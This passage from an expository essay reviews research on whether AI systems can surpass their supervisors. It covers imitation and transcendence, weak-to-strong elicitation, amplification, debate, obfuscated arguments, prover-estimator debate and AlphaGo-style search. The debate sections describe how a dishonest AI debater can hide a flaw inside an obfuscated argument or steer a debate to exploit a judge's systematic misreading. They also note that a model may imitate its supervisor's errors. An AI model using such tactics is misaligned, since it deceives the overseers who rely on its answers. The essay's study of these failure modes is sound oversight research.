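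A recent experiment also suggests that the learner's assumptions matter. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and used the curve in place of the estimates. For people who worked without help, this reduced the average error of about 16°F by 0.75°F. The gain was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, which the participants found hardest, and American cities showed no clear gain.

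Averaging the estimates for neighboring months worked about as well as the curve. Both methods work because temperatures change gradually through the year, so a sudden jump in someone's estimates is probably a mistake. Neither can help a person who thinks Sydney is hot in July, because that person's estimates may already form a smooth curve that peaks in the wrong season. Other participants could look at predicted temperatures for an American city of their choice before they answered. Their average error was 3.4°F lower, more than four times the improvement from smoothing.

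### Imitating a crowd

A language model is far more flexible than a weighted sum. With enough data, it can learn to reproduce its sources in detail, including how often they make each mistake. Whether it can still outperform them depends partly on how it chooses its answers.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study a model that learns only by imitation, with no ratings or rewards. They say that it *transcends* its sources if its average reward is higher than the best source's. Suppose that $k$ experts each answer the same kinds of question equally often, and that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. A model that fits this data perfectly gives each answer with the average probability

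$$\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

If the model then draws its answers at random with these probabilities, its expected reward $R$ is the average of the experts' rewards:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the model can't beat the best expert. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount. By the same reasoning, an imitator of the approver in the earlier worked example would get the approver's 0.49.

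The result depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 1, the model gives each answer as often as its training data would suggest. As the temperature falls toward 0, it gives the likeliest answer more and more often, until it gives only that one. Zhang and colleagues point out that this works as an implicit majority vote among the experts. They prove that if always giving the likeliest answer beats the best expert, then so does every temperature below some level.

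A learner can filter out the mistakes of even one expert if those mistakes are random. A chess player might find the best of ten moves half the time and otherwise pick one of the ten at random. The player would then make the best move 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An imitator sampling at temperature 1 would play the moves at the same rates, but at a temperature near 0 it would play the best move almost every time.

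A vote can also make a mistake more frequent. If 60% of players fall for the same trap in some position, an imitator falls for it 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. The agent in the worked example did badly for the same reason when the approver overrated C enough to rank it first.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models on game records from Lichess, a free chess website. The records contained only the moves and the final result, with no board positions, rules or indication of which players were strong. One model learned from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

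At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they had learned from, which is what the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

The researchers also used Stockfish to examine where the improvement came from. In games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of this gain came from a relatively small number of positions, in some of which it exceeded 5 points. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them avoids most of the blunders.

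Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model did not improve because its players were not diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Something that the stronger players all fail to see may keep them from reaching 2000. To check this, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in the same position, and found that the variety fell as the rating limit rose. They could measure it only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

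The explanation fits the theory, but three models are not much evidence for it. The two models that improved both stopped near 1500, which could also mean that a network of this size can't play much better than that without being given the board position. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors, as their models did, is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

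### Denoising, selection and generalization

Voting is one of several ways an imitator can surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each with facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with a different mix of true and false beliefs, wrote the training texts.

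*Denoising* again works by majority vote. Each expert knew a random fraction of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. These false beliefs were so scattered that the correct answer was usually more common than any particular wrong one, even when only a small minority of experts knew it. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' at temperature 1.

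*Selection* depends on who writes about what. Zhang and colleagues assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer any question, but in reality lawyers write more about law than engineers do. A model that imitates all the text on a subject therefore mostly imitates the people who know it. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling at temperature 1 can beat both only if

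$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from expert $a$. On average, the expert who is better on a question has to be the one who writes more about it.

Selection can remove errors that most people share. Suppose a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer are each always right about their own subject, and each takes a multiple-choice test that has four options per question and covers the three subjects equally. The table shows how often each expert, and a model that imitates all three, would be right.

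| Outside their own subject, the experts ... | Each expert | Model at temperature 1 | Model at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| share the same misconception | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| share the misconception but write only 10% of the texts each | 33% | 80% | 100% |

In the second row, two people with the same misconception outvote the one who knows better. In the third, the person who knows better writes 80% of the texts and wins the vote. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with simulated experts. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on texts from enough experts was almost always right, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew.

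Approval data may lack this advantage. People choose what to write about, but a contractor who rates whatever comes next in the queue rates unfamiliar subjects as often as familiar ones. If most contractors share a misconception, the approval predictor is in the situation shown in the second row. A developer could partly fix this by sending legal questions to lawyers and medical ones to doctors.

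*Generalization* covers questions that none of the experts can answer. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which river runs through that town, but no expert knows which river runs through the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know. On two-step questions that required knowledge from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers are common. More varied phrasings of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time, because it only had to recall two facts that some expert had known.

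This is the only one of the three routes that produces an answer none of the sources had, though the answer still follows from what they knew between them. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery and present their three routes as a starting point rather than a complete list.

### The elicitation argument

A language model has already learned a great deal by the time anyone rates its answers. Some researchers therefore think an approver only has to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, which is called *elicitation*, rather than teach it to do the task well.

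Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for models more capable than the people supervising them. If a model can write complicated code, they reason, it should also have a sense of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor therefore only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows", rather than teach it new capabilities. They hope the model will then solve even hard problems for which the supervisor's labels are incomplete or wrong.

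Labels can be much less accurate when they only need to elicit an ability a model already has than when they need to teach it. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 70% of them right. A model that can already classify them correctly could still follow many different rules, such as giving the correct answer or answering "true" whenever a statement sounds formal. Correct answers match about 700 of the labels, while a rule unrelated to the truth matches about 500. Training on the labels therefore clearly favors correct answers, and a model that learns to give them will be right nearly every time, even though the supervisor mislabeled 300 statements.

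Unlike a majority vote, this could work even if the supervisor's mistakes are systematic. Truthful answers match the 700 correct labels whether the 300 mistakes are scattered or all come from the same misconception. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, predicting what the supervisor would say, as the SmartVault's human simulator does, fits the labels even better than truthful answers do. Burns and colleagues accept that a strong model might learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels.

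The disagreement is therefore about whether training will lead a model to do the task well or to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The case for elicitation is that a pretrained model already favors some patterns over others. Burns and colleagues expect strong pretrained models to have good internal representations of the tasks that matter, such as whether code follows instructions. If such a representation exists, a little training may be enough to connect it to the model's answers, whereas the model might have to learn a particular supervisor's mistakes from scratch. The linear formulas had a much cruder version of this advantage, since they couldn't represent the errors a clinician made on bad days and so left them out.

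Burns and colleagues tested the idea by having weaker models supervise stronger ones, and they give two reasons why it could be harder when humans are the supervisors. First, future models will probably have detailed representations of how people think and behave, because they learn from so much human writing. They might then find it as easy to imitate a human supervisor's mistakes as to answer truthfully. Second, today's models have read many examples of people doing the tested tasks well, but superhuman performance may not appear in the training text at all. A model capable of it might therefore hold the relevant knowledge in a form that is harder to elicit with a supervisor's labels.

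## The view that the approver can be strengthened: amplification and debate

Filtering and elicitation try to train a better system from the approver's existing judgment, while amplification and debate try to improve that judgment. In the latter two, the approver works with AI systems about as capable as the one in training, so the help improves as the system does. If that works, the limit becomes what the approver can recognize with help, which may be much more than the approver can recognize alone.

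### Amplification as an algorithm

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, explain *iterated amplification* with the example of a person comparing two plans for a city's transit network. The person may have no idea which plan is better, and evidence from the finished network would take about ten years to arrive. But the person can still ask which plan serves more people, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. Given good answers, the person only has to weigh them.

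Call the person $H$ and the model in training $X$. $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ stands for $H$ working with several copies of $X$. One cycle of training goes like this:

1. $H$ reads a hard question and writes a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of $X$ answers the smaller question. $H$ reads the answer and can ask more.
3. $H$ combines the answers into an answer to the hard question.
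4. Training adjusts $X$ to give that final answer directly, with no human and no smaller questions.

The fourth step is distillation. The next cycle uses the improved copies, so

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\big).$$

At the start $X$ answers at random, so $H$ gets no useful help and $X$ learns only what one person can answer alone. Suppose $H$ always splits a question into three smaller ones for $X$ to answer. After the second cycle, $X$ imitates a person with three assistants. After the third, each assistant has three assistants of their own, for a total of 13 people, and after the eleventh, $X$ imitates an organization of 88,573 people. Each cycle still takes only one person and a few calls to the model. Christiano and colleagues reduce the human labor further by training a second model to predict how $H$ splits questions and combines answers.

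The only standard for a good answer comes from how $H$ combines the smaller answers, for instance in deciding how much disruption during construction is acceptable for a better network. Christiano and colleagues trained $X$ by imitation, but they suspect that many real applications would learn a reward function from $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ and train $X$ to maximize it, which would make the amplified human the approver.

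### A tree of humans consulting humans

With unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time, the cycle would settle on a system that further amplification doesn't change. Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a massive tree of people who consult one another to answer questions. Each person has helpers, who have helpers of the same kind, and so on without end:

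$$\text{HCH} = \text{Amplify}^H(\text{HCH}).$$

The ceiling for a model trained this way is whatever the whole HCH tree would conclude, and the tree might work out far more than any of its members could. Hubinger mentions that the tree could still fall short if some hard problems need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. This isn't an obstacle if people can always break a task that is too hard for them into easier ones, and only the trained people who supply the data need to be able to do so.

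This view therefore depends mainly on the assumptions that hard questions can be broken into parts a person can handle and that errors in the parts do not build up on the way to the final answer.

### Can hard questions be split?

Christiano and colleagues think the first assumption is weaker than it seems, because the work doesn't have to be divided efficiently. If ten copies of $X$ working together do only 10% better than one, $X$ can still learn from the difference, and the next cycle starts from a slightly higher level. The copies can work one after another, so a problem doesn't need parts that people could tackle at the same time. Careers and office politics don't get in their way either. Human organizations have all these handicaps and still often outperform individuals.

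Yudkowsky doubts this would work. He imagines helpers who each work for one day, because training needs too many examples for anyone to spend a month on each. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day. He does not see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, since no single helper has time to understand it. They could pass messages according to rules that add up to a more intelligent program, but then the program would be doing the thinking and the helpers would only be carrying out its steps.

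Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the meal they want. By the same reasoning, the helpers' good intentions would not constrain a plan that none of them understands. He adds that the process has no outside test of whether it is improving, so it can only reach conclusions that the helpers' own thinking would eventually reach.

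Christiano accepts that a system of well-meaning parts can behave badly. He thinks bad behavior results from specific optimization pressures, and he hopes to combine weak helpers in ways that add ability without adding those pressures. He also agrees that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers even with only a short time each. He says the remaining disagreement is about how far intellectual work can be split up, and he would like to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

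The objection is strongest for ideas that take more time to learn than any one helper has. Scientists also rely on colleagues whose work they only partly understand, but each scientist has had years to learn a specialty. A helper who has only a day must rely on summaries by others who had no more time.

### Do errors build up?

Suppose a final answer depends on 1,024 small answers, all of which have to be right. If $X$ gets each one right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the final answer is right only 36% of the time. If $X$ gets each one right 99% of the time, the final answer is almost never right.

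Repetition helps if the errors are random. Asking each small question three times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy of each answer from 99% to about 99.97%, and the final answer is right 74% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which voting does not remove.

Christiano and colleagues saw errors accumulate in simple experiments that used a hand-written program in place of $H$. One task was to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of splitting than $X$ had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers from $X$ to produce one of its own. The loss was small enough that $X$ learned all five of their tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. However, unlike questions in transit planning, every question in these tasks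 had a definite answer and a known way to split it.

### Debate as a game

In amplification, the human has to think of the smaller questions, whereas in debate an opponent looks for weak points and gains by finding them. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

In debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. An approval predictor can judge most of the debates to save human time, and after training, users can take the system's first answer without a debate.

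Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and temperatures, because the debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. If Alice instead responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would be conceding that Alaska was not the best answer, and Bob should win.

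For example, suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments that total 51,200, and Alice claims that they total 51,300. The judge has no time to add them up. The rules require Alice to state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to her total. Since her total is false, at least one of the two sums must be false too. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one payment is left.

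| Halvings so far | Payments in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 25,820 | 25,720 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 12,910 | 12,810 |
| 9 | 641–642 | 195 | 95 |
| 10 | 641 | 137 | 37 |

After ten halvings, the judge looks up payment 641, sees 37 and rules for Bob. The judge has done ten additions and read one entry out of 1,024. A list of about a million payments would take only ten more halvings. If Alice had told the truth throughout, every figure would have been correct, so Bob would have lost wherever he pointed.

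Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, and the judge only has to check whether one number is prime at the end. In both cases Bob has to know which half is false. If he knew only that the total was wrong and chose halves at random, he would find a single false payment in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

### What optimal play can decide

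To study how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a procedure $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI proposes an answer $x$ to a question $q$ and the judge checks it without other help, the pair can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x\; H(q,x),$$

which reads "there is an $x$ that passes the check" and describes the problems in NP. With an opponent who can reply, the form becomes

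$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots).$$

Alice has a statement that lets her answer any reply from Bob, and so on until the judge can decide. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, computer scientists believe, much more. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a deterministic physical process for exponentially many steps.

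In theory, amplification can solve the same problems as debate, because polynomially deep recursion can also solve the problems in PSPACE. But debate can solve some of them with fewer levels. If the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate about the best vacation needs only two turns, because the second debater will name a better destination than the first if one exists. Amplification's tree of helpers has to work through all the destinations.

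"Optimal play" assumes that both debaters always find their best statement, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe, and that the judge always carries out the procedure correctly. Training also has to reach this state and stay there, and Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why it should. They describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts winning by lying again. They present the result as an analogy showing how little the judge's own ability might matter, and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

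### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption about the debaters' computing power turned out to be a serious weakness. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows it does, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number $N$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $N$ and none above $N$, so it has none at all. One of these claims must be false. But to say which, the honest debater would have to find the factors, and RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible. Splitting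 the range further creates the same difficulty each time.

Bob was in this position when he knew only that the total was wrong. He can say there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Almost every step of the flawed argument is also correct, so the judge would have to check a large share of the steps to tell the two arguments apart.

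An honest debater could probably counter this trick by explaining that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Barnes and Christiano were more troubled by debates about physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string, because the bad arguments looked like good ones. In their recipe for dishonest debate, the debater picks a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim to defend or collected enough false ones to support almost anything.

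They concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. This removes most of debate's theoretical advantage over unaided checking. Amplification has the same problem, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

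Barnes and Christiano trace the difficulty to how experts know things. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because of an instinct formed by hundreds of similar problems. Justifying that answer in steps a layperson can check may take an enormously long argument, and the instinct doesn't help much in finding the mistake in someone else's argument.

### Writing the whole argument out

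One reply is to require a debater to show all its reasoning, so that a dishonest debater can't hide an error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. In outline, one debater writes out the complete reasoning for the contract in steps that a person could check, the other looks for a faulty step, and a human examines only the disputed point.

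Under their assumptions, the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a calculation of $T$ steps that runs in limited memory, the honest debater needs on the order of $T\log T$ steps. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the calculation is.

The drawback is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the reasoning that leads an AI system to an answer may be short, while the version a human could check is far too long for the system to write out. A physicist with well-trained instincts has the same problem. A debate that explores only a few branches would avoid writing out the full argument, but it brings back the risk of obfuscation.

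### The prover and the estimator

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the branching argument but changes what Bob has to do. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice is the *prover* and splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then picks one for further debate and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains points if his later estimates, or the human's verdict in the last round, show she was right about the direction, and loses points if they show she was wrong.

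Suppose that Alice splits a false conclusion into four claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true while remaining certain that the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a claim, says that 75% is too low and sends it to the human, she gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw.

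Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with not too much more computing power than Alice can always produce estimates good enough to stop her from profiting by dishonesty. The bound on the computation he needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ when a claim is split into $q$ smaller claims. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten, so each split has to produce only a few claims.

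An honest Alice has a harder time, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on each part of a true argument. She can count on winning only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose each smaller answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. A split is $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for every $\epsilon$, even if the errors fall in the most damaging pattern. A review of medical studies can meet this condition comfortably. If two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. But if a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to sink it.

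Stability also affects how long training takes. With ten claims at each of three levels, if Bob picks at random, he finds a lone flaw in one debate out of 1,000. If $\rho$ is 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of $4^3 = 64$ debates.

An honest Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false argument, but the judge may also reject true arguments that aren't stable enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use this kind of debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Some of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments were long chains in which one error could undo the conclusion, so the stability condition would probably exclude them unless someone found a more stable way to make the same case.

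The theorem also had to be corrected, because an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three of the co-authors found the error and fixed the definition. Even the corrected result concerns what the debaters gain on average and does not guarantee a correct verdict on every question.

### How little the judge has to read

If debate works, it can take very little of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem a debate of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the judge has to read from the debate and its question grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

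In a calculation with $2^{20}$ elementary operations (about a million), Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means, then one bit for its result and two for its inputs, 23 in all. This assumes Bob can find the error, since the model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the theoretical result doesn't address obfuscation. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a single yes-or-no judgment may take an expert all afternoon.

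In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to do without the second AI. They think it may be unrealistic to assume that the two systems are equally capable and have good reason to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. Computer scientists have long known how a weak checker can question a single powerful prover, but the classic methods require a precise mathematical definition of the task. They don't carry over to tasks that depend on human judgments, because a protocol can request those judgments but can't examine how people reach them.

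No single-prover method can cover all such tasks, because when a conclusion depends on every human judgment being correct, the checker has to verify every one. Chen and colleagues therefore look for special cases. The main one is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change, so spot checks are enough. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 judgments and can be false only if more than 1% of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, a checker who samples 300 judgments at random has about a 95% chance of finding an error. The same sample size would be enough for a million judgments. The second special case replaces the human judgments with a source that behaves like a simple polynomial, and this algebraic structure means the checker needs only one query.

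Robustness resembles stability, since both rule out conclusions that depend on a single detail. Chen and colleagues also use the legal contract as an example, but a contract that one comma can ruin is not robust. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question, but this helps little with a long document. If 100 people judge each of 10,000 clauses, changing about 50 of the million answers can reverse the verdict on one clause. A debater rewarded for finding the bad comma is more useful here than a random sample.

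### When judges share a mistake

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the guarantees for doubly-efficient debate and single-prover protocols define a correct answer by human judgment. If the judges share a misconception, such a protocol can faithfully enforce it.

Debate can make a rare systematic error decisive, because the debaters influence where the argument ends. Suppose the payment ledger is handwritten and the judge always mistakes the clerk's 1s for 7s. Alice claims a total that is 6 too high and assigns the whole difference to a payment of 31. Bob correctly follows the false sums to that entry, the judge reads it as 37, and Alice wins. She can do this every time, even if the judge would misread only a few entries in the ledger. If the judge instead misread 1% of entries at random, she would win at most about 1% of such debates.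 For Bob to win against the systematic error, the rules would have to let him dispute the judge's reading, and he would have to persuade the judge that the entry is 31.

Irving and colleagues discuss a human version of this problem called *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggest a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. Like the implicit vote among chess players, a jury reduces scattered errors but reinforces shared ones. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. If a common misconception means that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same juries are right 25% and 2% of the time.

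Their other suggestions would change the judges or the questions. Developers could give more weight to people who do well on tests of reasoning, give judges better instructions and practice, or identify and leave out the kinds of questions that people judge badly. To do any of these, developers need some evidence of where judges go wrong, and a vote among the same judges can't provide it.

Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by the judge in a simpler setting, where a person questions one AI system and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. They assume known limits on how often a false claim can pass a check and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying one out. Adding checks lets through fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time and a true claim passes 98% of the time. Ten checks then let through at most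 one false claim in 1,000 and accept 82% of true ones, while twenty let through about one in a million but accept only 67% of true ones.

These limits have to hold whatever the AI system outputs. If the judge has a blind spot, a false claim within it may pass every check, however many are run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list systematic errors in human input among the problems they hope later protocols will address.

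## The view that search and real outcomes lift the limit: lessons from games

Amplification and debate give the approver better help, but a person still judges which answers are good. In the board game Go, the rules determine who won a finished game, even if every expert who watched it misjudged the moves. David Silver, who with Sutton criticized reliance on human prejudgment, was first author on the papers about AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind programs that overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. These systems are old, but their designers also rated the playing strength of versions with parts missing, which helps show where the improvement came from.

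### The parts of AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the player who controls more of it at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

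A *policy network* learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time. The researchers then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and trained it to favor moves from games it won. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

A *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on the results of human games, it memorized them, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training positions. So they had the self-play network play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each, which nearly closed the gap between the two errors. The human collection contained only 160,000 games, whereas a program can generate as many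 results as the available computing power allows, without anyone rating a move.

### One step of search

AlphaGo combined the networks through *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each position $s$ that it has already examined, a simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

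$Q$ is the average evaluation, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, of the positions that simulations have reached through this move. $P$ is the probability that the imitation network assigns to the move, $N$ is the number of times simulations have tried it, and the constant $c$ controls how widely the search explores.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network estimates its value, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end, where the rules determine the winner. AlphaGo averages the two results and updates $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the path. After many simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

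Suppose $c=5$ and the search has tried an obvious move 100 times. The move has $P=0.5$ and $Q=0.1$, so it scores about 0.35. An odd-looking move has $P=0.01$ and no tries, so $Q$ starts at 0, but its exploration bonus is 0.5, so the search tries it next. If the resulting position looks excellent, with an evaluation of 0.6, the odd move scores 0.85 and the search returns to it. If the evaluation is −0.3, the score falls to −0.05 and the search goes back to the obvious move. The human-trained network therefore affects how soon the search considers a move, but its influence shrinks as evaluations accumulate.

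### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues rated several versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, where a player 230 points ahead wins about 79% of the time. Fan Hui, the European champion, had an Elo rating of 2,908.

| What suggests moves | What evaluates positions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | Nothing (no search) | 1,517 |
| Simple patterns | Played-out games | 1,457 |
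| Simple patterns | Value network and played-out games | 2,077 |
| Imitation network | Value network | 2,177 |
| Imitation network | Played-out games | 2,416 |
| Imitation network | Value network and played-out games | 2,890 |

On its own, the imitation network was weaker than the players it had learned from. Its training games came from players ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the amateur scale, but comparison with other programs suggests it played at about 3 or 4 dan.

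Search with played-out games added 899 points, and this version won 96% of its games against the network alone. Every part of it that chose moves had learned from human games. The policy that played out the simulated games was very poor, matching the human move only 24% of the time. But each simulated game ended with a real score, and the search could average over many of them. By the same rough comparison, the combination played at about 8 dan, so imitation and real scores brought the program up to the level of the human players it had learned from. The full version, which added the value network trained on self-play, was about as strong as Fan Hui. A larger version running on many machines beat him 5–0 in their formal match.

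Real scores alone achieved much less. When simple patterns replaced the imitation network, search that played games out to the end did slightly worse than the network did without search, presumably because too much of the search time went to bad moves.

The stronger self-play network was also worse than the imitation network at suggesting moves to the search. Silver and colleagues think this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If a network puts nearly all its probability on one move and that move is wrong, the search is slow to examine the alternatives. But a value network based on the self-play network's games evaluated positions better than one based on the imitation network's games.

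### Expert iteration

AlphaGo searched only while playing, and its policy network never learned from the moves that search found. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, added that step and called the method *expert iteration*. The "expert" is a slow tree search and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network. Each round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
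2. The expert searches from each position and recommends moves.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice to match these recommendations without searching.
4. The improved apprentice guides the expert in the next round.

Within a single round, the expert limits how good the apprentice can become by imitation. But this limit rises from round to round, because a better apprentice makes the same search stronger.

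Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first network imitated a plain tree search and played about as well, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by this network then won 97% of its games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations would have given it a win rate of only 56% against the original version, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone. After further rounds of training, none of which used human games, the program beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, in 75% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and in 59% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

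### AlphaGo Zero

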